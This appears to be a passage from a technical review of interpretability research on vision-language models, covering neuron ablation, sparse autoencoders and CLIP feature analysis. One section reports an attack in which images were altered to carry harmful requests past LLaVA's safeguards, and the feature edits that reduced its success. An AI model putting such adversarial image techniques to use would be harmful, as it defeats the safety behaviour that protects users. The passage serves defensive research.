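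The entropy score's poor result is partly due to how it was applied. All 25 masks were selected by activation probability from one pool of low-entropy neurons, which was at most five times the size of a single mask. Each neuron in the pool therefore appears in at least five masks on average, and masks that overlap this much can hardly separate 25 cultures. Like entropy ranking's weak results on four tasks, this result is not a fair test of the formula.

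Results within the merged groups are mixed. When Zhao and colleagues selected neurons separately for seven Spanish-speaking countries, removing Mexico's neurons lowered Qwen's accuracy on Mexico by 6.8 points, or 11 questions. For Chile and Uruguay, the drops were about six and four questions. They divided India by language, and removing the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by four points. Since all the questions were in English, the Indian groups may have been too varied internally, or too similar to each other, for this method to separate them.

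The study also gives differing accounts of where these neurons are. The introduction reports concentrations in the middle and late layers. The results for Qwen show clusters in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8, with relatively few neurons in deeper layers, although those selected by ConAct are spread more evenly. The summary of the results places them in the early and middle layers. In LLaVA, ConAct selects relatively many from layers 0 to 6, while mean activation difference tends to select from layers 15 to 24. Because the pattern depends so much on the selection method and the model, it is weak evidence of where a VLM processes culture.

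Some of the neurons selected for India may respond to the names of Indian festivals rather than to culture, regardless of the photograph. The activations include text tokens, and the question about tilgul lists four Indian festivals as possible answers. Repeating the selection without the images, or with the names replaced, would show how many of the selected neurons depend on the photograph.

### What shuffled labels would add

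Zhao and colleagues compared their masks with one random set of neurons. This is a weak control because ConAct tends to select neurons whose activity varies between groups of inputs, and such neurons might matter more than random ones for any question. A better control would be to shuffle the culture labels among the questions, keeping the group sizes the same, and repeat the selection and ablation.

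This would produce 25 masks for groups unrelated to culture, so the gap between "own" and "other" groups should average close to zero. Repeating the shuffle would show how much the gap varies by chance. If 20 shuffles in LLaVA gave gaps of up to 0.9 points in either direction, the observed gap of 0.76 would be weak evidence of specialisation. The overall drop from these masks would also show how much damage comes from removing the kind of neuron ConAct selects.

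The small size of some groups is another reason to compare them with shuffled groups. Qwen answered only 39 of the Japanese selection questions correctly, compared with about 600 in the combined Spanish group. Pangea answered 22 of the 101 Japanese questions correctly, fewer than expected from guessing among four options. With 22 examples, one unusual photograph accounts for almost 5% of the data. Activation probabilities vary more in small groups, so a small group is more likely to have the highest value for a neuron by chance. Shuffled groups of the same sizes would reproduce this effect.

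Shuffling the labels can't rule out other differences between the labelled groups. If the photographs from Norway contain more snow, neurons for snow will look like neurons for Norway, and shuffling won't reveal the error because random labels don't select those neurons consistently. To deal with this, researchers could compare photographs of the same subject, such as food or buildings, across countries.

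Le and Li's language study also lacks a shuffled-label control, and the main experiments in *MMNeuron* compare only against random neurons. Shuffling the labels in those experiments would have shown, even without ablation, how many low-entropy neurons exceed the threshold when the domains are meaningless.

### Emotions in speech and faces

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used ConAct to look for neurons associated with anger, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral expression. They studied three models that accept both images and speech: Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For each emotion, they selected the top 0.5% of decoder neurons twice, once using 100 faces that the model had recognised correctly and once using 100 speech recordings. They tested the neurons on 300 new faces and 150 new recordings per emotion.

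They also tested the neurons selected from speech on the faces, and the neurons selected from faces on the speech. The table shows how removing an emotion's neurons changed accuracy on that emotion, in percentage points.

| Neurons and test | Gemma | MiniCPM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face neurons, faces | −25.8 | −10.3 | −10.4 |
| Speech neurons, faces | −18.1 | −5.3 | −7.2 |
| Speech neurons, speech | −14.9 | −5.3 | −11.7 |
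| Face neurons, speech | −8.5 | −4.1 | −7.3 |

In Gemma, about 77 more of the 300 faces showing an emotion were misclassified, a far larger effect than the one in Qwen2.5-VL, which was eight questions per culture. Average accuracy on the other emotions never changed by more than 2.6 points, and five random masks had almost no effect on average.

The transfer between speech and faces is especially useful evidence. Zhao, Sun and colleagues didn't use shuffled labels, but a neuron selected for a peculiarity of the angry voices in one dataset should have no particular effect on angry faces in another. The transferred masks still had between 52% and 78% of the effect of masks selected for the same kind of input. The two sets of neurons overlapped only slightly, so many of the neurons they don't share may have similar functions.

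It is less clear that these neurons help the model recognise emotion. Removing the anger neurons could simply make the model less likely to answer "anger". It would then misclassify more angry faces but mistake fewer sad faces for angry ones, so accuracy on the other emotions would rise. Removing the face neurons changed accuracy in this way in all three models. Increasing the neurons' activations by 50% raised accuracy on the matching emotion and lowered it on the others, as expected if the model had become more likely to give that answer.

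The researchers randomised the order of the options and had the models answer with a letter, so the neurons probably don't just promote a particular word. They acknowledge that neurons in late layers may partly represent the choice of a category. Reporting how often each model answers "anger" for faces that aren't angry would help separate a change in perception from a change in willingness to give that answer. The speech results also need some caution because MiniCPM's accuracy started at 27.5%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

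### Subjects and languages in text-only models

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) propose that whether categories have separable neurons depends on whether they differ at the level of tokens in the training data. They compared two sets of four categories in three text-only models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One set contained school and academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. The other contained English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

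For each neuron, they measured the average size of its activation in each category and calculated each category's share of the total. A neuron that responded equally to all four categories would have a 25% share for each. They left out the 0.1% of neurons with the largest average activations, which should exclude neurons like the five that break LLaVA.

None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for a subject, while between 0.65% and 1.14% did for a language or code. Yet a simple classifier identified the subject from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about the subject, but it is spread over many neurons, each with only a slight preference.

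Masking the top 2% of neurons for each category gave a similar contrast. For languages and code, masking a category's neurons raised the prediction error on that category by 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, beyond the effect of masking random neurons. An increase of 1.82 nats means the probability of the correct token falls to about a sixth of its original value on average. The error on other categories changed by no more than 0.06 nats on average. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the mask raised the error by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

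Removing subject neurons lowered accuracy by 0.121 to 0.181 on the matching subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 on the others, so Armstrong and colleagues' description of the pattern as flat is too strong. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, the gap is at least 4.5 percentage points in every model. Zhao and colleagues treat a similar gap, 4.88 points in Qwen2.5-VL, as evidence for culture-sensitive neurons. The two results differ mainly in the damage elsewhere. Removing subject neurons lowered accuracy at most 2.4 times as much on the matching subject as on the others, whereas the ratio for cultures in Qwen2.5-VL is more than 8.

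Even the neurons for code aren't used only for code. Removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K's English word problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons, which is 24 to 36 more mistakes on a test of 150 problems. Removing the neurons for English had a smaller effect in all three models.

The experiments don't test the training-data explanation, since Armstrong and colleagues didn't train models on different mixtures of text. They also tested languages by prediction error on running text and subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the difference in tests may explain some of the contrast. Like the other studies, theirs compares the selected neurons with random ones but doesn't shuffle the labels. The preprint is also unfinished in places. The share of the maximum damage attributed to the top 2% of neurons is about 94% in its introduction but 72% in its results.

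Still, the proposal implies that neurons for visual domains should be easier to separate in VLMs than neurons for cultures. Medical scans, scanned documents and satellite pictures differ across almost the whole image, while photographs from two countries may differ in only a few patches. The results so far suggest the opposite, since removing Huo and colleagues' domain neurons from the decoder had less effect than removing Zhao and colleagues' culture neurons. But Huo and colleagues selected theirs by entropy and tested them only on the matching domain. Selecting neurons for the same five domains with ConAct, and testing each set on all five, would be a much better test.

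## Learned features in place of single neurons

In Armstrong and colleagues' text models, a classifier could identify a text's subject from the activations, although no single neuron responded much more strongly to one subject than to the others. Results like this suggest that the neuron may be the wrong unit of analysis. If each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts, sorting neurons into visual and text groups could miss much of a model's specialisation.

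### More concepts than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores each concept as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and can store more concepts than it has neurons. This invented model stores three concepts in two neurons, whose activations can be negative.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Contract | −0.5 | −0.866 |

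Snow at strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.732). Neither neuron represents only snow, and switching off neuron 2 to remove snow would also damage the model's handling of contracts. The dot products of the activations with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so a later layer that ignores negative values can still recover the strength of snow exactly. Recovery is less accurate when concepts occur together. If a dog and snow are both present at strength 1, each has a dot product of 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

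### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded vectors to find such directions. It converts each vector x into a longer list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zₖ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous feature activations. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

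In the example, suppose b is zero and both matrices contain the three concept directions. The autoencoder converts (−1, 1.732) into (0, 2, 0) and rebuilds the vector exactly. The list (1, 3, 1) would give the same vector, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. However, its penalty is 5λ instead of 2λ. Training therefore favours (0, 2, 0), which has only one active feature. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

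The autoencoders in the studies below take the residual stream or CLIP's final output as input. The "neurons" these studies compare with features are single coordinates of those vectors, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which somewhat favors using individual units for individual purposes. The residual stream has no such step, so evidence that its coordinates mix concepts is weaker evidence that feed-forward neurons do too.

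### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder and measured how similar the images that activate each feature are. They rescale a feature's activations to between 0 and 1 and use a second image encoder to measure the similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images. The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

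MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

A feature that responds only to koalas should score high, and one that responds to both telephones and rulers should score lower. The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give any rarely active feature a score near zero, so the reported scores of up to 1.00 must come from the weighted average that the paper describes in words.

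In a test of the score against human judgment, 71 people compared pairs of image sets and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their majority choice matched the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was about 56% when the two sets had nearly equal scores and over 93% when their scores were far apart.

For CLIP's last layer and an autoencoder with four times as many features as coordinates, features scored higher on average than raw coordinates. The size of the gap depended on which encoder was used to measure similarity.

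| Encoder measuring similarity | Raw coordinates | Features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The raw coordinates' scores are almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 under DINOv2. This is probably because a raw coordinate has some value on every image, so after rescaling, nearly every image counts toward the score. The score is then close to the similarity of two random images, even if the coordinate's top images all show the same thing. A feature that is zero on most images doesn't have this problem. The gap between the two kinds of score may therefore reflect both how rarely features are active and how well they separate concepts.

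A measure based only on top samples gives a much smaller gap. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared the 20 images and 20 texts that most activate each unit with random ones. An autoencoder raised the average coherence score from 0.520 to 0.675 for texts, but only from 0.380 to 0.385 for images.

### Steering LLaVA with a feature

Pach and colleagues also inserted an autoencoder with 65,536 features after the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They fixed one feature's activation at a chosen value for every image token and left the decoder unchanged. When they raised the "pencil" feature far enough, LLaVA wrote about pencils in response to a white image and a request for a short love poem. When they lowered the features for knives and laptops below zero, LLaVA left those objects out of its descriptions but still mentioned the others.

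In a larger test, they steered 1,000 features one at a time while asking LLaVA to name, in one word, what a white image showed. The similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names average 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase is nearly half the difference between them. The study doesn't include steering along random directions, which would show how much of the change depends on the learned features.

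These interventions change what the decoder receives from the image. They show that a feature in the vision encoder can affect the answer, but not whether the decoder has separate features for images and text.

### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan and colleagues sorted features by modality in CLIP, whose image and text encoders both produce vectors in one shared space. For each dimension d of that space, they calculated a Modality Dominance Score over more than 10,000 image-caption pairs:

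R(d) = average of |image value| / (|image value| + |text value|)

If a dimension has the value 0.6 for an image and 0.2 for its caption, that pair contributes 0.75. A score near 1 means that images produce much larger values than captions do. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all dimensions, the sorting rule is:

- vision-dominant, if R(d) is above μ + σ
- language-dominant, if R(d) is below μ − σ
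- cross-modal, if R(d) is between them

The rule classifies each dimension by how its score compares with the others. If every dimension scored between 0.6 and 0.8, those at the low end would count as language-dominant even though they all respond more to images. If the scores followed a bell curve, the rule would always label about 16% of dimensions vision-dominant, 68% cross-modal and 16% language-dominant, however specialised they were.

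The paper first appeared in February 2025 as *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*. This account follows the later version with named authors, except for the shares below, which come from an anonymous submission of *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* that gives them as numbers. The two versions have the same formula, sorting rule and test results. The submission lists four sets of shares and four model names, and the table assumes that the two lists are in the same order.

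| Model | Language-dominant | Cross-modal | Vision-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.5% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| DeCLIP, also trained within each modality | 17.3% | 64.5% | 18.3% |
| CLIP with non-negative contrastive learning | 12.1% | 73.9% | 14.0% |
| CLIP with a sparse autoencoder | 19.7% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

Both versions describe the autoencoder's distribution as the most balanced, which is hard to reconcile with 45.9% vision-dominant and 19.7% language-dominant features. Either the order is different or the description is wrong.

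The removal test conflicts more sharply with the text, which calls cross-modal features the majority. The test uses a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, and lists 426 vision-dominant, 554 language-dominant and only 44 cross-modal dimensions. The sorting rule can't produce these counts, because at most half of any set of numbers can be more than one standard deviation below the mean, and 554 of 1,024 is 54%. Either Yan and colleagues used a different cutoff for this test or the counts are wrong.

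In that test, they set each group to zero and used a simple classifier to sort images or texts by the remaining dimensions. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first without the selected dimensions and then without the same number of random ones.

| Dimensions removed | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| 426 vision-dominant | 75.0 / 75.7 | 70.2 / 69.4 |
| 554 language-dominant | 76.0 / 75.6 | 68.3 / 69.3 |
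| 44 cross-modal | 76.9 / 77.3 | 71.2 / 71.0 |

The differences are in the direction a dissociation test requires. Compared with random removal, removing the vision-dominant dimensions reduces performance only on image classification, and removing the language-dominant ones reduces it only on text classification. But no difference exceeds one percentage point. Removing over half of the dimensions reduces performance by at most three points, so most of the information the classifier needs must be available in several places.

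### Probing and editing CLIP features

Yan and colleagues probed CLIP by removing features from images and captions of men and women and measuring the change in gender classification. Removing vision-dominant features from images changed the results by 17.65% for women and 5.64% for men. Removing language-dominant features from captions changed them by 7.27% for women and 28.67% for men. They conclude that CLIP represents femininity more through visual features and masculinity more through text features. They also removed equal numbers of random features as a baseline but don't report those results, so the groups could also differ in how easily removing any features changes their classification.

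An editing experiment gives clearer evidence. For each of 50 written harmful requests, the researchers altered a landscape photograph so that CLIP's vector for the photograph resembled its vector for the request. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with the request in 73.26% of attempts. The researchers then adjusted the pictures again so that a chosen group of features matched those of a harmless image.

| Features matched to the harmless image | Attack success |
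|---|---|
| None | 73.26% |
| Vision-dominant | 62.71% |
| Random | 54.28% |
| Cross-modal | 35.44% |
| Language-dominant | 24.89% |

The groups had equal numbers of features, so the choice of group matters. The harmful request reached LLaVA's vision encoder as an image, yet changing language-dominant features removed most of the request's effect. "Language-dominant" here seems to describe a feature's content, such as the meaning of a phrase, more than the format of the input.

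The last experiment mixed features of a horse picture into Stable Diffusion's representation of the prompt "Please draw an animal". Mixing in language-dominant features produced a recognisable horse without the picture's background. Mixing in vision-dominant features carried over textures and background, and distorted the image at high strengths. These few examples fit the same interpretation, though they were not backed by measurements.

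### Features inside the decoder

CLIP's encoders are separate networks, so its features can't show whether a decoder specialises after image and text tokens are combined. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, addressed this with an autoencoder on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a newer version of LLaVA. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and they examined the first 5,000.

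For each feature, they found the five samples with the highest average activation over image tokens and the five with the highest average over text tokens. A larger VLM then proposed a concept for each set, or none if the samples had nothing in common. A feature counts as multimodal if the similarity in meaning between its two concepts is above 0.8 according to two separate models. Otherwise it belongs to the modality whose concept fits its samples better.

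This gave 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features, and left 2,107 unlabelled. The multimodal count falls to 23 at a threshold of 0.9 and rises to 223 at 0.7. But only 249 features had a concept for both modalities, so the multimodal group would be the smallest at any threshold.

The visual count is much less certain. An earlier study found visual concepts for 1,391 of the same 5,000 features, whereas Lanza and colleagues found 470, or 602 including the multimodal ones. The newer concepts match the images better, but relabelling the same features changed the count threefold, so it depends heavily on the labelling. A "textual" feature may also respond to image tokens in ways that the larger VLM couldn't describe.

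*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) trained one autoencoder on both image and text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, the features had a MonoSemanticity score of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Some of this gap may come from the encoders used to measure similarity, since changing the encoder moved the scores of CLIP's raw coordinates from 0.01 to 0.48. But some features do mix concepts, including a park-bench feature that is also active on grass.

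To reduce this mixing, Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring image patches that attend to one another and trained features to cover whole groups. At layer 15, the overlap between an object's region and its best-matching feature rose from 0.516 to 0.594, with 1 being a perfect match. How well a feature corresponds to one visual concept therefore depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder.

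### The case for keeping neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so everyone who studies LLaVA-1.5-7B has the same ones, and researchers can find them without extra training and ablate them directly. Inserting an autoencoder replaces the model's own vector with an approximation. In one of Pach and colleagues' autoencoders for CLIP's last layer, with 20 active features per image, the reconstruction accounted for only 66.8% of the variance, so about a third was missing before anyone changed a feature.

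Features also depend on how many can be active per image. With one active feature, the average MonoSemanticity score was 0.37, but the reconstruction accounted for only 31.3% of the variance. With 50, the score was 0.07 and the reconstruction accounted for 74.9%. The training data matter too. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts autoencoders from a text-only model to a VLM's decoder. Those trained on text tokens stayed closest to the original features, while including image tokens changed the features more, especially in early layers. Autoencoders may learn different features even from the same data, according to Paulo and Belrose's "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", cited in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026).

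None of this refutes superposition, because a neuron can be easy to find and still mix several concepts. But researchers can use both units together. If fₖ is the vector an autoencoder uses to detect feature k, the direct contribution of neuron n to that feature is

aₙ (fₖ · oₙ)

This is the attribution formula for words, with the feature's vector in place of the word's. For a gated decoder, it again needs the factor vₙ. Computing it would show whether a visual feature depends on a few neurons or on thousands. Ablating the neurons with the largest contributions would test that result in the model itself.

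### Do the three classes survive?

The visual and text classes found among single neurons also appear among learned features, both in CLIP and in LLaVA-NeXT's decoder. In the decoder, textual features outnumber visual ones, just as text neurons outnumber visual neurons in LLaVA. The size of the shared class is much less consistent. It makes up 82% of CLIP's dimensions in one count and 4% in another, and under 5% of the labelled features in LLaVA-NeXT's decoder.

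One reason may be that the same concept can have different directions in images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) allows for this in its model of joint image-text vectors. If "dog" has one direction for photographs and another for words, an autoencoder may learn two features, which a researcher would count as one visual and one text feature although both represent dogs. Conversely, a single feature can serve both modalities when image tokens activate features learned from text. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses text-trained autoencoders to interpret image tokens. In earlier work, image tokens fitted text features only in deeper layers, but this paper finds that the delay doesn't occur in every decoder. The size of the shared class could therefore vary with the layer and the model.

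There is still little evidence that the decoder needs these classes. Lanza and colleagues strongly activated one visual, one textual and one multimodal feature while LLaVA-NeXT generated a story, and the multimodal one seemed to change the text most. One feature per class is too few to compare the classes. A dissociation test on large groups of visual and textual features would be more informative.
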